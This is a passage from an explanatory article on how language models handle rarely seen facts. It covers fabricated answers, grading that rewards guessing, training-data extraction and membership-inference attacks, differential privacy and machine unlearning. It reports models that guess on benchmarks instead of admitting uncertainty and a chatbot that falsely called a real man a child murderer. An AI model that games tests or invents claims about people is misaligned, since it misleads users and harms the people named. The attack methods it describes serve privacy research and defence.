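| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
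| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

When asked directly whether nonexistent things existed, GPT-OSS usually answered no, but it still gave locations for four out of five of them. A question that assumes a person exists, such as when Varnham was born, may therefore be riskier than asking the model whether it has heard of her.

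Neither size nor specialised training reliably reduced fabrication. Llama 3 70B explained invented terms 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8B version. One medical model fabricated about half as often as the general model it was based on, but another medical model and a legal one fabricated more often than their base models. The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to decline more questions about common ones, so part of their success came from general caution. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand, 11 still contained false claims about something related.

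Jung and Gonen tested whether invented things can stand in for rare ones by comparing abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with rates for real things that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but only 0.322 with rates for common things. Models that often decline questions about invented things therefore tend to decline questions about rare ones too. But the rates need not be equal, and a model could abstain far more often on invented things in every test. An answer about a rare but real thing might also be correct, so a benchmark of invented things can't predict how often answers about rare facts are false.

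Some answers counted as fabrications may have been judged too harshly. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a sensible explanation of the phrase wouldn't be entirely false. The invented terms don't include names of people. Recombining parts of real names would be an unreliable way to invent a person, because the result may well be someone's actual name.

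### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on example questions and answers. Some of these answers contain facts the model doesn't have. If the examples include Varnham's birth date and the model never stored it, fine-tuning trains it to state a date it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information can reduce false answers at first and then increase them. The models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, which would explain why the increase comes later. Stopping training early should therefore limit false answers, but the models would also learn fewer of the new facts.

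A common explanation is that the model learns a general habit of answering, even when it lacks the fact. The leakage that Sun and colleagues measured suggests another explanation, that details of the new facts spread into answers to unrelated questions. The first would lead to fewer abstentions and the second to wrong answers that resemble the new facts, and both could happen in the same model.

Fine-tuning can also teach models to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage refusals, and that its developers reported better factuality scores. The features that control these refusals were already present in the base model, so fine-tuning appears to have repurposed an existing signal.

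### How tests reward guessing

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may stop doing so if developers optimise it for tests that penalise that answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why false answers persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

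They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right,

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

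| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2% | 0.02 | −2.92 |

A model that guesses Varnham's birth year with a 2% chance of success gains slightly on average under ordinary grading but loses almost three points under the new rule. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, because developers can ignore separate tests of false answers while competing on the main ones. Stating the threshold also lets the same model score well whatever the threshold is. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses will score higher under some penalties, and one that often guesses will score higher under others.

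The argument shows which behaviour scores best but doesn't measure how much benchmark scores shape training. Developers release some models that often decline to answer, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show, so other incentives must also matter. The rule also works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. When a common fact has displaced a rare one, the model may be 95% confident in the wrong answer and will give it at any of the usual confidence thresholds.

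Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a mistake depends on the harm it would do, which varies with the user and the task. They note that their three-way grading counts a date that is wrong by a day the same as one that is wrong by a century. It also has no category for useful answers between a specific date and "I don't know", such as "probably around 1930".

Some developers already use tests that penalize wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes factual tests at Anthropic, run without search, that score a model by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With this one-point penalty, a model still raises its expected score by answering when it is only slightly more than 50% likely to be right.

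### Scores in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores factual recall the same way. Its test covers subjects such as law, health, business and software, and models answer without search. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In late 2026, the leading model scored 54 out of 100 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

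Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. This is easy to misread as a share of all questions. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 54% accuracy with an 88% hallucination rate and describes the rate as a share of all answers, but only 46% of the answers could have been wrong. Converting the published figures gives approximate shares of all questions:

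| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than 46, so it must have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and left about half or more unanswered or only partly answered.

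A newer version of a model can also be less cautious than the one before it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

These questions are about professional subjects rather than private people, so models are probably much less accurate on facts like Varnham's birth date. For such facts, the most relevant figure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the correct one. Fable 5.1 did so in about two-thirds of those cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in about one-ninth.

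## Personal data that appears once

Suppose Varnham's obituary ends with an email address for her niece, who is alive and appears nowhere else on the web. Training on that page could harm the niece in three ways. The model might output her real address. Someone might work out that the page was in the training data, even if the model never outputs any of it. Or the model might generate a false claim about her. Preventing one of these harms may not prevent another, and may make it worse.

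### Leaking a true detail

Wei and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could extract personal details from the Hubble models. The texts they had inserted included short biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and long random ID. The simulated attacker prompted the model with part of a biography to obtain a missing detail. The attacker either let the model continue the text or checked which of ten candidate answers (15 for email addresses) had the highest probability under the model.

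When the prompt contained most of the biography, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens were close to 100% accurate for biographies with just 16 copies. They were much less accurate when the attacker knew only the name. With short prompts, details near the end of a biography were generally harder to extract, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results would suggest. The model could complete the random ID, which came last, from the full biography but not from the name alone. Email addresses were an exception, and the attacks often recovered them whatever the prompt.

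The highest success rates overstate the danger to most people, because an attacker who knows most of a biography may already have the page it came from. Some correct answers also aren't leaks, because Hubble models trained without the biographies could sometimes guess a person's nationality from their name.

Wei and colleagues show the attack rates for biographies with one copy only on a graph. They give exact figures for a related test, in which they did little better than chance at distinguishing biographies inserted once from biographies left out. A model that retains so little of a page is unlikely to output an email address from it.

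Ordinary web text shows a similar dependence on repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in it. Sequences with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one, rather than the ten times expected if models reproduced sequences in proportion to their number of copies.

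If that relationship is a power law, output rises with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies would multiply output by eight. Doubling the number of epochs also doubles the exposures, but it only tripled output. Part of the apparent effect of copying may therefore come from the kind of text that websites copy, such as licences and advertisements, which also tends to have many near-copies.

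Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the C4 web corpus and the other on a deduplicated version of it, without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. The second model output about one-twentieth as much training text. Deduplication can protect someone whose details appear on many mirror sites, but it can't help someone whose details already appear only once.

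### Finding out that a text was used

Membership inference means telling from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It does the most harm when the dataset itself is sensitive. If a clinic trains a model on its records, for example, showing that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient. Showing that a public obituary was included reveals much less, and a niece named in it might even use that finding to show that a developer had processed her data.

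The simplest method is to check whether the model's loss on the text is low, but some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never read them. The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a large pool of text. About half of them will have read the obituary. The attacker records the loss that each one gives it, and uses the two groups to estimate how losses vary among models that have and haven't read it. The attacker then calculates

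likelihood ratio = (likelihood of the target's loss if it read the text) ÷ (likelihood of that loss if it didn't)

Suppose the average loss per token is 2.98 for models trained on the obituary and 3.00 for models that weren't, a gap about as large as the one Banaei and colleagues measured. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, the target model's loss of 2.97 is about 1.3 times as likely if it was trained on the obituary as if it wasn't. This is weak evidence that it was.

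Researchers usually report an attack's success as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. If every text had the same gap and spread as the obituary, the AUC would be about 0.64.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the attack on a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When they trained models for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. It was 0.553 for the largest model, though it didn't fall steadily with size.

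The attack worked much better when the model had seen each text twice. For a 44-million-parameter model, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one epoch on the full dataset and 0.744 after two epochs on half of it, with the same total number of tokens. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily the attack could detect a text and how easily the model could reproduce it, so a text that an extraction test fails to recover can still be detectable.

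Few outsiders could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, even if they knew how its developer had trained it. Wei and colleagues tested attacks that need no reference models, using the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC was 0.52 to 0.57 for biographies that appeared once in training, 0.63 to 0.69 for those that appeared four times and 0.87 to 0.90 for those that appeared 16 times. Random assignment makes these results more reliable than those from some earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks compared articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer articles.

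A few texts can be easy to detect even when an attack's overall AUC is close to chance. In their deduplication study, Kandpal and colleagues tried to identify which of a model's generated sequences were copied from its training data. For sequences that occurred once in that data, their best attack had an AUC close to 0.5. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of new sequences, it correctly flagged 10% of the copied ones, a hundred times as many as guessing would.

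Even so, most flags would be wrong. About one in 1,000 generated sequences was a copy, so a million sequences would include about 1,000 copies. If each copied sequence had occurred once in training, the attack would correctly flag 100 of the copies and wrongly flag about 1,000 other sequences.

### Inventing a false detail

In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and went to prison. The story gave the man's full name and included details that resembled his real life. By October 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint, according to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026).

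The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate, and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is wrong. One legal question is whether a confabulation counts as personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The law would then treat a false biography given in reply to a factual question differently from a crime story that a user had asked for.

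The case doesn't show how often ChatGPT's training data mentioned the man, if at all. ChatGPT could have memorized the realistic details or guessed them, so keeping his data out of training wouldn't necessarily have prevented the story.

### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single record can change the behaviour of the trained model by more than a set amount. For any possible outcome,

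P(outcome, trained with the record) ≤ e^*ε* × P(outcome, trained without it) + *δ*

The inequality also holds when "with" and "without" are swapped. *ε* is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. *δ* is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. The probabilities account for the randomness in both training and sampling.

Suppose the outcome is that the model correctly gives the day and month of Varnham's birth. A model trained without her obituary would guess right about one time in 365, or 0.27%. With *ε* = 2, training on the obituary can multiply that probability by at most e², about 7.4, which brings it to at most 2.0%, ignoring a tiny *δ*.

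If several records state the date, the multiplier applies once for each of them. Three records give e² × e² × e² = e⁶, or about 403. Multiplying this by 1/365 gives a ceiling above 100%, so the guarantee no longer provides useful protection. The full date is harder to guess, so the protection lasts slightly longer:

| Records that state the date | Multiplier | Ceiling for day and month (guessed 1 time in 365) | Ceiling for full date (guessed 1 time in 18,250) |
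|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 55 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 403 | No useful limit | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 16% |

To achieve this guarantee, the training program calculates a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total. The model still learns patterns shared by many records, because their gradients point in similar directions, but the noise obscures a detail from a single record.

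*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Google model with 1 billion parameters that was pretrained with this method. Each update used about 518,000 sequences and added noise of about 0.61 times the gradient limit in every direction. If all 100,000 updates count equally, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 190 times the limit. Training used each sequence about four times on average, so one sequence can contribute only about four times the limit over the whole run. A pattern found in 1% of sequences can contribute more than 5,000 times the limit in a single update.

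VaultGemma's guarantee (*ε* ≤ 2.0, *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than a person, a document or a fact. The developers sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but they sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. An obituary that fits in one sequence and appears once gets the full protection in the table's first row. If the developers had sampled it seven times, the guarantee would set no useful limit even for the full date.

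The same inequality limits membership inference. With *ε* = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen sequences can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of the sequences used in training. The guarantee still allows an AUC of up to 0.88, well above what Hayes and colleagues achieved against ordinary models trained for one epoch. Its limits can be looser than the results of real attacks because differential privacy covers the worst case, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

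To test for verbatim memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near-copies differing by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of its training text. The test can't detect facts that a model can recall in other words, but the formal guarantee of differential privacy covers those too.

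This protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and 6% for the largest GPT-2 model. VaultGemma's developers say it is roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

### Privacy and false answers

A model that hasn't learned a fact may still answer questions about it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues investigated whether differential privacy therefore leads models to make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all written after GPT-J's original training data was collected. They fine-tuned one version without differential privacy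 and others with *ε* = 16 and *ε* = 8.

The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. They scored the text with FactScore, which uses a language model to split it into separate claims and calculates the percentage that the real article supports. They also tested VaultGemma and three models pretrained without differential privacy:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
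|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with *ε* = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with *ε* = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters, *ε* = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score by 4.8 points on the AI articles and 4.0 on the science articles. Differential privacy removed most of that improvement. The differences between the private and non-private versions were statistically significant, except at *ε* = 16 on the AI articles. Only one private score was below the original model's, by 1.3 points, which may be noise. In these tests, differential privacy mainly stopped the model from learning new facts, and there is little sign that it made the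 model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

Human ratings suggest a larger gap. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 AI articles. On the articles where both models had a FactScore of at least 50%, the average accuracy rating was 0.51 without differential privacy and 0.43 with *ε* = 16. The share of claims supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The students often disagreed with the automatic judgments about whether the source supported a claim, so the FactScore differences are only approximate.

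None of the comparisons with VaultGemma isolates the effect of differential privacy. Gemma 3 1B is a similar size but had a newer training recipe and different data. Gemma 2 2B had the same data but is about twice as large. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before most of the subjects of the AI articles existed, so VaultGemma's higher score on those articles shows that it learned newer facts. On the science articles, the two models scored about the same, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2 XL's couldn't have.

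Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear for a private model to learn it. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. When trained without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch (15 times in total). When trained with *ε* of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch (900 times in total).

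These thresholds probably don't apply to pretraining. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and the dataset had fewer than 600 statements per epoch. VaultGemma's training spread its noise over batches of half a million sequences, so a fact repeated across many sequences could still affect the model. But larger batches don't help the model learn a fact stated only once, because the privacy guarantee limits that fact's influence regardless of batch size.

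Differential privacy also made the fine-tuned models less certain, spreading their probability over more possible next tokens. In principle, a model could abstain when it is uncertain, but the researchers tested models that continued writing the article and didn't train them to decline. Their results therefore show how much differential privacy harms models that always answer. The harm may be smaller for a chatbot that often declines to answer.

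### Limiting output instead of training

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) developed *Anchored Decoding*, a method that leaves the trained model unchanged and restricts what it outputs. They designed it mainly to prevent copying of copyrighted books, and suggest that it could also reduce leaks of sensitive details. It combines a large model with a smaller "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, it chooses next-token probabilities as close as possible to the large model's, while keeping their divergence from the safe model's within a budget. The resulting probabilities have the form

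combined probability ∝ (safe model's probability)^*w* × (large model's probability)^(1 − *w*)

The method uses the smallest weight *w* that stays within the budget. It carries unused budget over to later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text the large model has memorised.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, the method removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. At that level of protection, 53% of the claims in the biographies it generated were correct, compared with 44% for the best competing method and 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was about 10% slower than with the large model alone.

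Rare facts are difficult for the method because they can look just like memorised text. In both cases, the large model gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the safe model. Suppose the large model gives "1931" a probability of 90% as Varnham's birth year, and the safe model gives it 2%. With a budget of 1.5 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits), the combined probability can be at most about 56%. Reaching 90% would take about 3.2 nats, which is possible only if the method has enough unused budget from earlier tokens.

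He and colleagues measured this effect by grouping the subjects of the biographies by how often they are mentioned. Raising the budget improved accuracy for every group, but accuracy for rare subjects rose more slowly and levelled off at a much lower level. The large model was also unreliable about rare subjects, so the method wasn't responsible for that lower level. But the slower improvement means that a budget strict enough to prevent copying suppresses more of the large model's information about rare subjects than about common ones.

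When the method suppresses a fact, the safe model's guess can take its place. In one example, about the South Korean singer IU, the output at a budget of 0.5 nats per token had the correct birth date but gave her birthplace as Los Angeles. At 1 nat per token, the output gave Seoul.

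## Removing a rarely seen fact from a trained model

Varnham's niece might ask a developer to remove her email address from a trained model. The developer can easily delete the obituary from the training data, but the model's weights contain no separate entry for it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A model trained on the obituary only once may already behave that way, which makes it hard to tell whether unlearning has had any effect.

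### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the data to be removed. This eliminates every trace of the data but takes about as much compute as the original training run. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights with a little more training. It takes far less compute but doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone, so developers can judge it only by testing the resulting model.

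Even exact unlearning, which means retraining without the deleted text, can expose that text if an attacker has both the old model and the new one. The attack in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) favours tokens that were more probable under the old model than under the new one. In one setting, it scores each token by squaring its old probability and dividing by its new one. If the probability of "1931" falls from 30% to 2%, its score is 0.3² ÷ 0.02 = 4.5, while a wrong year that stays at 10% scores 0.1. The researchers removed a set of news articles from the fine-tuning data of Phi-1.5, a small open model, and repeated the fine-tuning. Given the first half of each article, the attack recovered 22.4% of the endings exactly, compared with 10.1% for the old model alone. The attack would gain little from a fact seen only once in pretraining. If that exposure had raised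 the probability of "1931" from 2% to only 2.04%, the score would be about 0.02.

A developer can't remove the obituary's effect just by subtracting the update it caused, because every later update started from weights that the obituary had already changed. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that the trained model and the text to be forgotten aren't always enough to produce the model that retraining without the text would give. For example, a learner that stores only the largest number it has seen would need the second largest to forget that number, but it didn't keep it. Saved checkpoints can supply some of the missing information. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports that one method based on them works best with a checkpoint from before the model first saw the text.

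### One step of gradient ascent

Many approximate methods build on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the text to be forgotten

Suppose a model has stored Varnham's biography well enough to give 1931 a probability of 60% as her birth year. It gives 1930 a probability of 10% and 1928 a probability of 5%, and spreads the rest evenly over 50 other years. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each step changes the scores of the years directly, with a learning rate of 1. The first step lowers the score of 1931 by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and raises the score of every other year by that year's own probability. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives:

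| Birth year | Before | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (correct) | 60% | 49% | 21% |
| 1930 | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 1928 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 50 other years together | 25% | 31% | 43% |

After three steps of gradient ascent, the model's most probable answer is 1930. Gradient ascent therefore makes the model give whichever wrong answer was already most likely, rather than teaching it to say "I don't know".

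As in ordinary training, the push on the correct year's score is strongest when the model gives that year a low probability. Trying to remove a fact the model hasn't learned can therefore change the weights more than removing one it has.

Updates that remove a fact also change weights that the model uses for other text. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) explains that a model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by losing the meaning of "capital", which damages its knowledge of other capitals. To limit this damage, most methods also train on a retain set, a sample of text that the model should still handle well.

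### How frequency changes the result

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One group of biographies, the high-count group, appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. The models also trained on questions and answers for half of the people, and learned to answer about 80% of questions about the other half.

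The researchers then tried to remove one attribute at a time, such as each person's employer, using only questions and answers. They compared gradient ascent, SimNPO, and refusal training. SimNPO makes smaller updates as the answer becomes improbable, and refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

Gradient ascent on the smallest model lowered its scores on questions about employers to below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography, it could still name many of the employers, scoring about 20 points higher on the high-count group. SimNPO showed a similar pattern. After refusal training, the models could still complete at least 98% of the biographies in either group, so they had learned to decline the question without losing the fact. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while failing the same questions.

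Removing facts about people's employers from the smallest model also damaged its knowledge of other people unevenly. Its scores on questions about people outside the target and retain groups fell by 25%, but its ability to complete their biographies fell by only 10%.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 7B with real facts about capitals and authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia. They counted how often the two names in each fact appear within 200 tokens of each other in the training corpus, and again found rarer facts easier to remove. When the model stopped giving the right answer to a question about a frequent fact, it could still almost always identify that answer as true, judging by the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". Similarly, on tests of general ability, scores fell when the model had to write its own answer but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests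 based on probabilities.

None of these facts was as rare as Varnham's birthday. The invented biographies in the low-count group appeared in each of 100 epochs. The typical low-count book and author appeared together 124 times in OLMo's corpus, and the typical low-count country and capital 4,897 times. The trend suggests that a fact seen once would be even easier to remove, if the model had stored it at all.

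The number of wordings a model sees and the text around a fact also affect how well the fact can be removed. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts in either one wording or three. Unlearning worked at least as well for the facts with three wordings in 44 of 48 comparisons, although many of the differences were small and each pair of models was counted twice, once for each of two measures. When models had learned from paragraphs about a person, removing a few scattered facts usually damaged the remaining facts almost as fast as the targeted ones. Removing everything about selected people worked better. This suggests that a developer could remove the whole obituary more cleanly than the niece's email address alone.

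Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether a fact survives unlearning depends on the method as well as on how connected the fact is to others. Before unlearning, models recalled facts about well-connected characters and politicians more often than facts about isolated ones. Training the models to give generic answers narrowed this gap but didn't close it. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, the well-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The researchers suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the set being removed, so the method changes the same weights repeatedly. That wouldn't happen when removing one isolated fact.

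### Removed text that comes back

Most unlearning tests use facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, and these may be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in two models that handle both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

The Hubble models avoid this problem because their inserted texts were part of pretraining. Wei and colleagues took biographies and book passages that had each been inserted 256 times, and tried to make the largest model forget half of them and keep the other half. They tested three methods, using general Wikipedia text as the retain set. To succeed, a method had to bring the model's performance on the first half to the level of the standard model, which was trained without the inserted texts. It also had to leave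 everything else unchanged. No method did this, and all three also weakened the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. Using those texts as the retain set instead of Wikipedia didn't solve the problem, and two of the methods did worse.

Huang and colleagues checked whether text stays removed when the prompt changes. They started with 50-token passages that GPT-Neo 125M could reproduce from the preceding 50 tokens, and applied three published unlearning methods. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage, some longer or shorter than the original and some with one word replaced by a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens that the model still reproduced, taking the best result for each kind of altered prompt:

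| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning (changes only some weights) | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning (switches off some units) | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Pruning prevented recovery better, but often left the model repeating itself. The model may have been able to predict some of the recovered tokens without having memorized them, and the longer prompts also revealed more of the passage. Still, a test with only the original prompt would have missed more than half of the fully recoverable passages.

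Changing the language can also bring a fact back. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed invented facts from Llama 3 in English. The model passed a standard forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. They recommend testing the original questions first, then paraphrases and translations, and finally deliberate attacks, though passing all three wouldn't prove that the information was gone.

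Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted news articles from an unlearning benchmark into pretraining data 1, 10 or 100 times, which makes it possible to test the removal of text that appeared only once in training. Neither Hubble's tests nor those of Huang and colleagues used such text.

### When the model may never have known

Before testing whether a once-seen fact has been removed, the developer must show that the model stored it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that an unlearning score is otherwise meaningless, since a method that did nothing would pass. Calderon and colleagues found that models often encode facts that they can't recall, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is absent. The developer should also prompt the model with the fact's original context.

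A correct answer after unlearning doesn't prove that the unlearning failed. If a person's email address is their name followed by a common email provider, a model that never saw it might guess it. *Leak@k* (2025) recommends sampling many answers because removed information can reappear in a few of them, but repeated sampling also makes lucky guesses more likely. A model that guesses a person's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance each time, has a 42% chance of getting it right at least once in 200 attempts.

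Unlearning could also damage similar facts about other people. Facts that the model barely knows seem most at risk, since a small change in probabilities can put a wrong answer ahead, but *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) provides some evidence against this. After researchers updated a nearby fact, four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong than rare ones. The study changed facts rather than removing them, so it's still unclear whether unlearning has the same effect.

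The model may also replace a true detail with a false one, as in the birth-year example. An invented address could belong to someone else. That person couldn't have it removed by asking the developer to delete a source document, because there isn't one. Further training or an output filter might suppress that address, but the model could invent another.

### Working through an erasure request

To handle the niece's request, the developer would first search the training data for her address, including mirror copies and other pages that mention it. Removing every copy keeps the address out of the training data for future models. The developer would then test the current model against a control.

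The best control is a model trained in the same way without those pages. If the obituary appeared late in training, the developer could restart from an earlier checkpoint and replace the obituary with another page, much as Banaei and colleagues did for the last stage of OLMo 2. Otherwise, the developer could check whether the model gives the real address a higher probability than hundreds of invented ones in the same format. This is weaker evidence, since the real address may get a higher probability just because it looks more natural.

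Suppose the address has ten tokens. The results might look like this:

| Test before unlearning | Original model, if it didn't keep the address | Original model, if it did | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the address after the obituary's own words | −30.0 | −2.0 | −30.2 |
| Correct addresses in 1,000 answers to a reworded question | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The first column assumes that one exposure produces a gain of about 0.02 per token, the average Banaei and colleagues measured. The model would produce the address about once in ten trillion attempts, so unlearning would have almost nothing to remove and could still do harm. In the second column, the model has clearly stored the address, so unlearning is worth trying.

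After unlearning, the developer would repeat both tests with altered prompts, translations and many samples, and compare the new model with the original and the control. The address's log-probability should be about −30, as in the control. A value of −60 would be worse, because an unusually improbable address could reveal that someone had removed it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends also comparing the models' internal states with those of a retrained model, since information can remain recoverable even when the outputs match.

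The developer should also check what the new model outputs in place of the address, how often it declines to answer, and whether it still answers questions about the rest of the obituary and about other rarely mentioned people.

### What regulators have said

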